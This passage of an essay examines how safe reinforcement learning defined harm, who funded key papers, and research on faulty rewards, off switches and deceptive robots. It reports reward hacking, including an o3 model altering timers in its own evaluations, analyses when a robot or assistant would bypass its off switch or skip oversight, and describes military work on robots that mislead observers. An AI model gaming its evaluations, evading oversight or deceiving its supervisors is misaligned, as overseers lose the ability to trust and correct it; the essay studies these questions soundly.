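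The surveys themselves account for some of the field's apparent narrowness. Brunke and colleagues review robotics, Wachi and colleagues consider only methods with explicit constraints, and *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* is narrower still. The four surveys also cite one another, so they are not independent. Only Gu and colleagues take a broad view of safety, and they cite a paper about a robot that has to learn what a person wants. That paper doesn't qualify because too few of the other surveys cite it.

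The rule also leaves out the 2016 paper on control barrier functions by Ames and colleagues, although all four surveys cite Ames on the subject. Wachi and colleagues cite the 2016 paper, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* cites one from 2014, and the other two surveys cite a 2019 overview. A rule that counts individual papers can miss an influential idea when its authors explain it in several of them.

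### Who paid for six of them

The table below lists the sponsors of six papers. Four introduced or developed the methods described in the previous section. The other two are alignment papers from Berkeley, one about a robot learning a person's goal and the other about a robot with an off switch.

| Paper | American military | Civilian government | Companies | Foundations and research centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
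| Achiam and colleagues | none named | National Science Foundation (NSF) | Berkeley DeepDrive, Siemens | none named |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Air Force Research Laboratory, DARPA, Army Research Office | NSF, Austrian Science Fund, German Excellence Initiative | none named | none named |
| Fisac and colleagues | Navy and Air Force research offices | NSF, European Union | none named | "la Caixa" Foundation |
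| Ames and colleagues | none named | NSF | none named | none named |
| Learning a person's goal | DARPA | NSF | Berkeley DeepDrive | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Future of Life Institute |
| The off switch | none named | NSF | Berkeley DeepDrive | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute |

The NSF, a civilian agency, is the only sponsor of all six papers. Military offices supported three, including one of the two alignment papers. DeepDrive, the consortium in which Berkeley chose the projects and member companies could comment on them, also supported three, including both alignment papers.

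So money from the car industry helped pay for a paper that takes the goal as given and for two papers in which the robot is unsure of the goal. The constraint paper and the first alignment paper share an author. DeepDrive's sponsors do not seem to have strictly required research about collisions. "The Off-Switch Game" discusses a driverless car, but only to argue that it shouldn't let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off.

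Both alignment papers, however, also had support from organisations concerned about advanced AI, while Achiam and colleagues name no such sponsor. The Future of Life Institute is a charity that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, Open Philanthropy is a foundation that has made AI risk one of its priorities, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI is an alignment research group at Berkeley. Perhaps DeepDrive let academics follow their interests, and these other sponsors made it easier to take an interest in goals. Three papers from one university can't settle that, but they show that a car-industry grant did not rule out alignment research.

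### Does the grant match the paper?

If sponsors were paying for a particular framing, we might expect a grant's subject to resemble the paper's, and sometimes it does. Fisac and colleagues thank the Navy for three grants and the Air Force for one, all from the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a series of military calls in which Widder and colleagues found control theory to be a lasting theme until about 2012. One of the Navy grants, HUNT, stands for Heterogeneous Unmanned Networked Teams, and the paper's method for keeping a flying robot from crashing obviously fits that subject.

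The link is looser for Achiam and colleagues. They open with an industrial robot arm that is learning to assemble a product and might damage the factory or hurt someone nearby. Siemens, one of their sponsors, sells factory automation, so the example may have come from there, though almost any roboticist might think of it. Their experiments use simulated robots that run in circles and collect apples, with no factories or cars. They do cite Mobileye's 2016 paper as avoiding the problem they were trying to solve by leaving safety to a planner that doesn't learn. So academics can pick up a company's ideas by reading its papers, without receiving a grant.

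In other cases the funder's purpose is a poor match for the paper's topic. Achiam's own support came from TRUST, a research centre for computer security. DARPA funded the first alignment paper through a programme called Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery. Gu and colleagues wrote their survey with partial support from the Human Brain Project, a European neuroscience programme that is unlikely to have wanted safe reinforcement learning defined as a constrained Markov decision process. The simplest explanation is that researchers used the money they had to do work they found interesting.

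Ames and colleagues name only three NSF awards, all from a programme on cyber-physical systems, which combine computers with machinery. Yet they wrote their paper "with a view toward automotive applications". The paper suggests that the method began with research on two-legged robots. While trying to keep a robot walking steadily, researchers noticed that they could write its stability conditions as a small optimisation problem. Ames and colleagues then added safety conditions to the same problem and used cruise control and lane keeping as examples. Cars suited the mathematics because a driver wants to reach a certain speed but must not get too close to the car ahead. A car company may have suggested the examples. The funding note lists none, but an NSF award can involve industrial partners that a paper never mentions.

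### Shared grants and hidden sponsors

A count of military-funded papers also depends on how we treat shared funding. The paper by Alshiekh and colleagues has an unusually exact funding note. Military grants supported the first and last of its six authors. An NSF grant also supported the last author and one other, the Austrian Science Fund supported two more, and the remaining author had German funding.

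If one military grant is enough to make a paper military, this paper counts as one military paper. If we divide it equally among its six named sponsors, three of which are military, it counts as half of one. If we count by author, it counts as a third. All three methods are valid, but switching from the first to the third would make military influence look much smaller even if the grants stayed the same.

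Most funding notes don't allow this kind of calculation. Fisac and colleagues say that "la Caixa" supported Fisac, an NSF doctoral programme supported Akametalu and a European grant supported Zeilinger. But they credit the Navy, the Air Force and the other NSF grants with supporting "this work" as a whole.

Funding notes can also omit the sponsors behind a research centre. Achiam and colleagues say that TRUST receives support from the NSF. In earlier papers, other researchers at the centre also listed the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and companies including Cisco, Intel and United Technologies. A table based only on the later note therefore records civilian money, though the centre's funding may once have been a mix of civilian and military. The Center for Human-Compatible AI began in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, but the first alignment paper's note does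 not name that foundation.

Some funding may also be counted twice. The first alignment paper's note lists DARPA's scientific discovery programme and a contract with the Defense Sciences Office as separate entries. That office is part of DARPA and ran the programme, so both entries may refer to the same money.

### Salaries don't appear in the notes

Three of the thirteen papers came mainly from company laboratories, at DeepMind, IBM and OpenAI, which pay their researchers salaries instead of funding them through grants. Someone searching the papers' funding notes would probably find no sponsor for these three and might classify them as unfunded.

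None of those companies makes cars or weapons, but their papers define harm in physical terms. IBM's researchers kept a robot arm from hitting things. OpenAI built a set of test tasks in which simulated robots avoid hazards, even though it was also working on learning goals from human feedback at the time. Researchers at Google-owned DeepMind had data-centre cooling in mind as well as robots, but they tested their method on a ball and a spaceship. This counts against the idea that researchers needed a military or automotive sponsor to define harm in physical terms.

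Car companies appear much more often in papers about applications. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers as examples of safe reinforcement learning in autonomous driving. At least five have an author who worked for a car or driverless-car company. Three of these papers have authors from BMW, one from Honda and one from Wayve, a British driverless-car start-up. So car companies seem to have contributed more to applying the methods than to inventing them. Counting only grant acknowledgements would miss much of that contribution.

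An author's affiliation can also hide defense funding. By the time Fisac and colleagues published their paper, one author worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and another for a robotics company, but Navy money had supported the quadrotor experiments. An affiliation usually shows where someone works when the paper comes out, which may be years after they did the research.

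### Which came first, the idea or the money?

American military award numbers include the fiscal year, and the four that Alshiekh and colleagues list date from 2015 and 2016. DARPA briefed bidders on Assured Autonomy only in August 2017, so that programme did not pay for shielding. Three of the authors were at the University of Texas at Austin, which later took part in Assured Autonomy with Galois. DARPA may instead have wanted people who were already doing this kind of research.

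Alshiekh and colleagues credit the idea of a shield to a 2015 paper by Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and two others, which attached shields to systems that did not learn. Bloem and Könighofer are the two authors who later had Austrian support. None of the Texas authors worked on the 2015 paper, so their military grants can't have produced the original idea. The grants may well have helped bring it into reinforcement learning, a smaller but still important contribution.

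The other three methods have longer histories. Researchers were publishing on constrained Markov decision processes by 1985, according to the references in Gu and colleagues, and Eitan Altman's standard book on them appeared in 1999. Reachability analysis comes from the theory of games between two opposing controllers, and Claire Tomlin, one of Fisac's co-authors, published a general computational method for it with colleagues in 2005.

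Barrier functions go back even further, as Ames and colleagues build on a theorem that the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Suppose h is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. Nagumo showed, in effect, that a system starting in the region will stay there if and only if h is never falling at the edge. The theorem has nothing to do with cars, but it already contains the definition of safety as staying in the region.

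The grants named in these six notes came too late to explain where the mathematics originated. Sponsors may still have been important, because some of the older work may have had its own military funding.

Researchers also had reasons to avoid crashes that didn't depend on the Navy, since a doctoral student might have only one quadrotor. Fisac and colleagues point out that a collision can end the learning process as well as hurt someone. They describe the precautions earlier teams took when learning systems controlled real machines. One team had a trained pilot ready to take over a helicopter by remote control, another practised power slides with a car on an empty test track, and a third flew its quadrotor inside a safety net.

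### How fast did the field grow?

Brunke and colleagues report that safe reinforcement learning grew from tens of publications to more than a thousand between 2015 and 2021. That implies growth of about 90% a year if "tens" means 20, but about 50% if it means 90. They give no search terms, so nobody can repeat the count exactly. The figure also doesn't show how much of the growth was particular to safety, because machine learning as a whole was growing quickly.

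A publication count would depend heavily on the search terms. Only four of the thirteen papers in the first table have the exact phrase "safe reinforcement learning" in their titles. The others use phrases such as "safe exploration", "constrained policy optimization" or "learning-based control". A title search for the field's name would therefore miss nine of its most widely cited papers. Searching abstracts would find more of them, but also many papers that mention safety only once.

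Researchers had finished ten of the thirteen papers by May 2018, when HRL Laboratories won its contract under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. Money from that programme probably came too late to shape how these ten papers defined safety. The call for proposals could have had some influence, because DARPA had briefed bidders in August 2017 and researchers working on the four papers dated 2018 could have read it. Earlier military grants and DARPA's general enthusiasm for autonomous vehicles could also have had some influence.

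The surveys also allow a rough count of what the field works on. Gu and colleagues begin with a long list of areas in which people have used reinforcement learning of any kind, with citations for each. They later give a shorter list for safe reinforcement learning. Counting the citations gives this:

| Area | Reinforcement learning in general | Safe reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 14 | 6 |
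| Autonomous driving | 6 | 8 |
| Everything else | 39 | 3 |
| Total | 59 | 17 |

Robots and driving make up 34% of the general list and 82% of the safety list. Finance, recommender systems, communication networks and games appear only in the general list. Of the three safety papers that aren't about robots or driving, two concern electric vehicles and one concerns video compression. The compression paper fits the mathematics of safety because it puts a limit on the size of the compressed video, though it has nothing to do with preventing injuries.

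These numbers are small, and Gu and colleagues offer both lists as examples, not as a complete record. They also cite one of their own papers on driving. A survey by people who worked in finance would probably look different. Still, the change is large, and it suggests that researchers became much more interested in vehicles and robots when they turned to safety. Sponsors would have liked that, but we would also expect it if people mostly worry about safety where a mistake can break a machine or kill someone.

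Brunke and colleagues' survey shows a similar pattern in robotics. It sorts methods by five kinds of task, all involving physical movement: stabilising a machine, following a set path, navigating, walking or running, and handling objects. That is natural in a survey of robotics, but readers who treat it as a survey of safe reinforcement learning in general will get a narrow idea of what safety can mean. Brunke and colleagues usefully leave open how to define safety in human-robot interaction, since a robot can upset or mislead someone without touching them.

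*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* says that both "scientific challenges and industrial demands" motivate its part of the field. That is probably right, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Counts of "AI safety" research as a whole would be even harder to use. Depending on the definition, the subject can include attacks on image classifiers, explanations of neural networks, learning from human preferences and the control of robots. A rise in the total could come entirely from work unrelated to safe reinforcement learning. Classifying papers on barrier functions as control engineering would also make the field look more concerned with goals than it is.

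### A count that would test the link

A better study would select papers by citation instead of by search term. It could collect every paper from 2012 to 2022 that cites either the 2015 survey by García and Fernández or "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The first group would supply most of the work on constraints, and the second would add work on faulty goals. Researchers could then draw a random sample from the combined list.

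Next, someone should remove the authors' names, employers and funding notes from the sampled papers, because a reader who knows that DARPA paid for a paper may judge it more military than it is. Two readers would separately answer the three framing questions for each paper (what it takes as given, what it tries to find and what counts as success) and record whether harm means a forbidden physical state. Other people would compile the funding records, including salaries, the sponsors behind research centres and the date of each award.

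A moderate sample could be enough. Suppose that 90% of papers with military or car-industry money define harm physically, compared with 70% of the rest. A study with about 60 papers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 90% compared with 80%, would take about 200 papers in each group.

Even a clear difference would not show that sponsorship caused it, because sponsors choose whom to fund and researchers choose where to apply. People who build drones are more likely to apply to the Navy, and they would worry about crashes anyway. The most informative comparison would follow the same researchers over time and check whether their definition of harm changed after a grant began. It should also include applicants whom the sponsor narrowly rejected, if the agency would release their names. They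 would be the closest match to the funded researchers, since they wanted the money and had similar ideas but had to work without it.

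## What happens when the goal itself is wrong?

Suppose a learned policy controls a car on an on-ramp, and its designers want everyone to have a short journey. Journey times are awkward to measure, so they reward the policy for the average speed of all the cars in the area. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on this reward in a traffic simulator. Small neural networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there.

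For example, suppose the reward is the average speed of 20 cars, with 19 on the highway at 30 m/s and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and everyone slows to 27 m/s, the average is 27 m/s. If it stops, the average is 19 × 30 ÷ 20 = 28.5 m/s. Stopping therefore earns more reward, even though the people in that car never reach their destination.

### A safe car that never arrives

The stopped car is extremely safe by the standards of all four main methods. Its stopping distance is zero, so the whole gap to whatever is in front is spare. It incurs no collision cost and needs no braking, and a shield against crashes would let it stay where it is. Many safety filters respond to an emergency by stopping the machine, so they have nothing to correct.

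A constraint rules out some policies, and the algorithm then picks whichever remaining policy earns the most reward. If the reward is wrong, the constraint helps only when it happens to rule out the policies that exploit the mistake. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats such mistakes as the normal case because it assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the system always optimises a substitute, called a proxy.

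A designer who noticed the stopped car could add a rule against waiting on the ramp for more than two minutes. But the policy would still gain from every second of waiting, so it would probably learn to wait just under two minutes. The robot in the Gather task similarly kept hitting about as many bombs as its limit allowed.

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and an Atari game. Some rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed, or measured the right thing in too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets. In five of the nine cases, more capable systems earned more of the written reward and less of the intended one. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly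 once the network was large enough, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

In most cases the written and intended rewards were also strongly correlated, so a designer who compared them on ordinary driving would have seen nothing wrong. Researchers still use the merging problem to study this kind of failure. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the stopped car also traps the cars behind it on the ramp, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes an adapted version of the problem among its tests.

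### The boat and the clock

The best-known case of reward hacking, in which a system exploits its reward, comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It describes a policy trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect how well a player raced. Instead, the policy learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

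A constraint against fires and collisions would have made it a better-behaved boat. It could still have circled the lagoon, only more carefully.

Language models now raise their scores by exploiting the software that evaluates them. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking*, a secondary summary last updated in January 2026, describes how OpenAI's o3 model modified the timers in its own evaluations. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found reward hacking in 1 to 2% of o3's attempts at tasks. The rate was 43 times higher where the model could see the scoring function. If a task rewards fast programs, changing the clock can be much easier than writing a faster program. Blocking access to the clock would be a good constraint, but someone has to anticipate the exploit first, and the constraint doesn't involve a machine's position or speed.

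### Are limits easier to write than goals?

Achiam and colleagues made a more modest case for constraints, which these examples don't refute. They argued that for many applications it "can be more convenient to specify both a reward function and constraints" than to design a reward that produces all the right behaviour by itself. On this view, constraints are useful because the reward has to capture less of the desired behaviour.

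In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten closely. Several of the team, including Knox, worked for the car-parts maker Bosch. For nine of the ten papers, they could compare how the reward scored a car that drives well but crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to the drive that ended in a crash.

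Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured staying parked. Suppose a completed trip scores 10, a crash halfway scores −90 and staying parked scores 0. Driving then beats parking if more than nine trips in ten succeed. If each trip is 10 kilometres, the break-even point is nine full trips and one half trip per crash, or 95 kilometres. For all nine rewards, the break-even distance per crash was no longer than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less, but that doesn't explain the other eight.

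A designer might set a low penalty on purpose, because a heavy one can teach a car that is just starting to learn never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty during training and raising it to its true value as the car improves. But all eight teams that described their process to them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), neither of the automotive standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 defines safety in a form that designers can use in a reward. The simplest approach is for the designer to pick a collision penalty by hand, but a near miss then carries no penalty.

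A limit on crashes would deal with the worst of these errors. People find it much easier to say how many crashes they would accept than how many minutes of travel a crash is worth. But Knox and colleagues also want a driving reward to cover the passengers' experience, wear on the car, obedience to the law and effects on people outside. Someone would have to think of each of these, find a way to measure it and choose a limit, and the car on the ramp would still be rewarded for the wrong thing.

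### Learning the goal from a driver

Other researchers had the machine work out the goal. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observed that they could drive competently but could not confidently write a reward function for "driving well". We teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating, and inverse reinforcement learning similarly uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward that would explain it.

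Abbeel and Ng assumed that the driver's reward was a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of facts about the state, such as whether the car is in the right lane or in a collision, and w is the list of unknown weights. The expected total reward of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) records how much of each feature the policy accumulates, with later moments discounted. If μ_E is the same record for the human driver, then

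|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

for any weights whose overall length is at most 1. A policy that spends about as much time in each lane as the driver, and collides about as often, will therefore earn about as much reward, whatever the driver's weights are.

The algorithm starts with a random policy. It looks for weights under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, then trains a new policy to do well under those weights. It repeats these two steps until the margin is very small. A designer can then inspect the policies and choose one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents this method as an answer to reward ambiguity, the problem that many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

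To test it, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car at 25 m/s on a highway where all the other traffic was slower, demonstrating five styles for two minutes each. In the "nice" style, the driver put avoiding collisions first, and in the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The next two styles were nice and nasty driving on the right side of the road. In the fifth, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The algorithm reproduced all five styles. In the nasty style, the driver was in a collision about 12% of the time and the learned policy about 13%. In the nice style, both figures were close to zero.

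DARPA paid for this work through a contract with the Department of the Interior, 13 years before Neema's briefing on Assured Autonomy. DARPA would later ask for proofs about explicitly stated goals, but in 2004 it was funding research on driving in which nobody had stated the goal.

The nasty policy also illustrates the method's main weakness, which is that the algorithm copies the demonstrator's behavior and has no means of checking whether that behavior is right. The method also depends on the list of features. The simulator's features covered only the lanes and the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, so a driver who slowed down near schools could not have taught the car to do the same.

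Matching the behaviour also doesn't reveal the driver's reasons. The middle-lane driver ignored other cars, but the weights behind the chosen policy gave collisions a small positive score. This made no difference on that highway, where staying in the lane mattered far more. On another road, a machine that used those weights might steer into other cars. Abbeel and Ng said explicitly that they guaranteed only the policy's performance, not the accuracy of the weights.

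### A game in which only the person knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a Berkeley alignment paper that DARPA and DeepDrive helped fund, has the person take part in the robot's learning. The researchers saw two problems with a robot that only watches a person. If it copies the person's desires, it might learn to want coffee for itself instead of learning to bring the person coffee. And someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they don't stop to show where the spare beans are.

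"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" sets up a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot starts with a range of possible goals and updates how likely it considers each one as it watches the person act. Neither player has to be told to teach or to learn, since both earn more reward when the robot understands the goal.

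"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5, probably well below, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 at first. But a robot that infers from this that the person is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50, which raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

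When both players use their best strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who just wanted the most valuable pair of items would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert will therefore misread a person who is trying to teach.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried this on a simulated robot that had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. An ordinary expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstration designed for teaching visited several good areas. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, the teaching demonstrations gave the robot a better estimate of the goal and better results when it acted alone.

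The calculation assumes that the person and the robot have agreed in advance how to interpret each other, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. If the person made one paperclip and one staple because they had run out of wire, the robot would draw the wrong conclusion about what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also did not consider groups of people who want different things, as people on a road usually do.

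### Why would a robot leave its off switch alone?

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether the machine would lose that reason if it were uncertain about the goal.

In their game, the robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it doesn't know how good the action would be.

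Suppose the action is worth +3 to the person with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the true value will allow the good action and veto the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8. That is 1.6 more than acting at once, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone even without a rule requiring it to obey.

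The gain depends on the robot's doubt and on the person's judgement. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the stakes. Waiting in the example is then worth 1.8 − 3.4e, which is more than 0.2 as long as e is below about 47%. A more confident robot will put up with far fewer mistakes:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
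|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 1.80 | 47% |
| 95% | 2.65 | 2.85 | 7% |
| 99% | 2.93 | 2.97 | 1.3% |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | any errors at all |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a slightly more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. The toddler in the driverless car is an extreme case, since the car has little uncertainty that it should drive safely to preschool and the child is a very poor judge. A robot that is 99% sure and wrong is the worrying case, because it would bypass a person whose judgement was good but not perfect, acting on its mistaken view of what would benefit them.

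Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want can't choose useful actions to propose. In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when more actions were available. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the goal only from the person at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about the goal from that source and then decide for itself.

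### When the person lacks information

A perfectly rational person can still be badly informed. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

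| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. With version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. With version 2.0 it is worth +2, so they agree. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

Both the person and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, even though the person is rational. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

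Avoiding oversight is harmless when the assistant really does share the person's interests, as the model assumes. But from outside, it would be hard to tell that assistant from one that avoided oversight for worse reasons. Giving the person more information, or the assistant less, is not a reliable remedy, since Garber and colleagues proved that either change can sometimes make the assistant ask less often. An assistant can always defer safely if the person knows everything it knows, but people are unlikely to know everything a very capable system knows.

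### Reading a reward as evidence

Most designers will keep writing reward functions because it is convenient. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) accepts this and has the robot interpret the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, taking into account that the designer wrote it with certain situations in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with dirt and grass, and it works. The robot later comes to lava, which Alice never considered, and it might drive straight in if it followed her reward exactly as written.

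Inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that works well in the places where she tested it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in the tests)

The number β is the robot's estimate of Alice's skill at writing rewards. Her maps had no lava, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in every test. The robot should therefore assign them equal probability, even though Alice wrote the second.

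The robot then plans for the worst case. Suppose the true score for crossing a square of lava could be 0, +5 or −10, and the direct route crosses two such squares. A detour loses 0.5 points. In the worst case the direct route loses 20, so the robot takes the detour.

In simulation, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no label for lava and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to use a weighted sum of the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made the true reward harder to infer.

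The robot's caution applies to anything unfamiliar, so it would also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer in such cases. Their method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. It assumes that designers make a simple kind of random error, but real mistakes may be systematic.

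Inverse reward design would not obviously help with the car on the ramp, either. It assumes that the written reward is reliable in the situations where the designer tested it, but the large networks exploited the average-speed reward in the same simulation they trained on. A robot using this method there might infer that the designers had wanted the car to stop.

### Driving examples in both kinds of research

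Driving gave researchers many reasons to question the goal as well as to prevent crashes, and defense and automotive sponsors funded some of the work on faulty goals. The Air Force's basic research office helped fund inverse reward design. The university group behind the Bosch study of faulty driving rewards lists DARPA, the Army and Navy research offices, General Motors and Lockheed Martin among its funders. *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning* (You, Lu and colleagues, 2019) applies inverse reinforcement learning to highway driving, and two of its four authors worked for Ford.

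Some people did both kinds of research. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote the 2004 driving paper and all three Berkeley papers in which the robot is unsure of its goal. He also co-wrote the 2017 paper on constrained policies, which takes the goal as given.

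## How did sponsors and researchers treat deception?

The military has funded a fair amount of research on deception, some of it older than DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which is evidence against the idea that defense funding led researchers to leave deception out. In a 2011 call for basic research that Widder and colleagues quote, Defense Department officials complained that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" instead of "average people with emotions". They wanted researchers to deal with imperfect information by "modeling deception".

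### Robots that hide

By then the Navy was already paying for research on robots that deceive an enemy. Its HUNT project supported work by two Georgia Tech roboticists (Wagner and Arkin, 2009) and also helped pay for the quadrotor that learned to fly without hitting the floor.

In *Acting Deceptively* (2010), Wagner and Arkin imagine a valuable robot at a military base that enemy soldiers are about to overrun. The robot has to hide in one of three corridors, and it could leave muddy tracks leading to a different one. They define deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". The definition comes from biology and doesn't require intent, so it also covers a camouflaged grasshopper.

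Their robot first checks whether deception is worthwhile, which requires that its interests conflict with the seeker's and that the seeker's choice affects it. Of 1,000 randomly generated situations, 19.1% met these conditions. The robot then works out what the seeker would have to believe to search the wrong place. It tries each available false signal on a model of the seeker and picks the one that comes closest to producing that belief.

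Wagner and Arkin tested deception with two small wheeled robots playing hide-and-seek. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and the hider made ten practice runs to each place to learn which markers it tended to knock over. In the trials, it set off towards one place, knocked over the markers that would suggest it was going there, then changed course and hid somewhere else. The seeker looked at the fallen markers and searched the most likely hiding place.

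The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. The other five failed because the hider knocked over the wrong markers or missed them. The 75% success rate is not far above chance, since a seeker choosing at random would pick the wrong place two-thirds of the time. A fairer comparison would be with a hider that went straight to its hiding place and left an accurate trail, but Wagner and Arkin didn't test this. They argued that in such a new area, beating a control might only show that the control was weak.

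Their simulations provide better evidence. The hider succeeded 78% of the time when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors, and 95% when it knew exactly which ones the seeker had.

The university's announcement, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, describes battlefield robots that could "successfully hide and mislead the enemy". Wagner and Arkin also suggested that a rescue robot might need to deceive a panicking victim to calm them down. Its designers would still have decided that it should deceive, but it would be deceiving the person it was helping. Wagner and Arkin called for a public discussion of what rules should constrain deceptive robots.

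### Planning around an observer's beliefs

Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, gave deceptive planning a general mathematical form. In an ordinary problem, the reward depends on the machine's state and action. In theirs, it also depends on what an adversary believes:

L(s, B, a)

Here s is the state, B the adversary's belief and a the action. In the main example, robbers head for one of several banks while the police watch and try to guess which. On arrival, the robbers gain if the police have guessed wrong and lose if they have guessed right. Given the rule the police use to revise their guess, the planner can treat the guess as part of the state and find the best plan by standard methods. That plan may start with driving towards a bank the robbers don't intend to rob.

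A second example involves camouflage on a grid of 25 squares. The machine earns a reward of 10 for each step at its goal, or nothing if the adversary believes it is at or next to the goal. Using camouflage subtracts 5 per step and hides the machine's position 90% of the time. A camouflaged step at the goal therefore earns a net 5 until the adversary notices the machine, which takes ten steps on average. In the best plan, the machine approaches under camouflage and stays until the adversary finds it, then leaves without camouflage and returns with it.

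The deception works indefinitely because this adversary has no memory. Ornik and Topcu say that better adversaries deserve study, and they are particularly interested in one that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which Abbeel and Ng had used to learn what a driver wanted. This adversary would use it to infer the machine's objective, and the machine would try to prevent this.

DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army Research Office paid for this work. The 2017 paper on shields, which Topcu co-wrote, lists the same three awards in its funding note. Both papers use temporal logic to restrict what the machine may do, so a machine could obey all its safety rules while carrying out a deceptive plan.

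### Misleading one's own side

In all of this military-funded work, deception is an ability the designer wants the machine to have, or a tactic an opponent might use. Alignment researchers worry instead about a system that misleads the people who train or supervise it without being asked to. In its 2026 calls, DARPA comes closer to this concern by seeking protection against AI agents that pursue their own goals.

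Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed in *When Your AIs Deceive You* how such a failure can arise from ordinary training. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of results and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The problem begins when those people can't see everything the system did.

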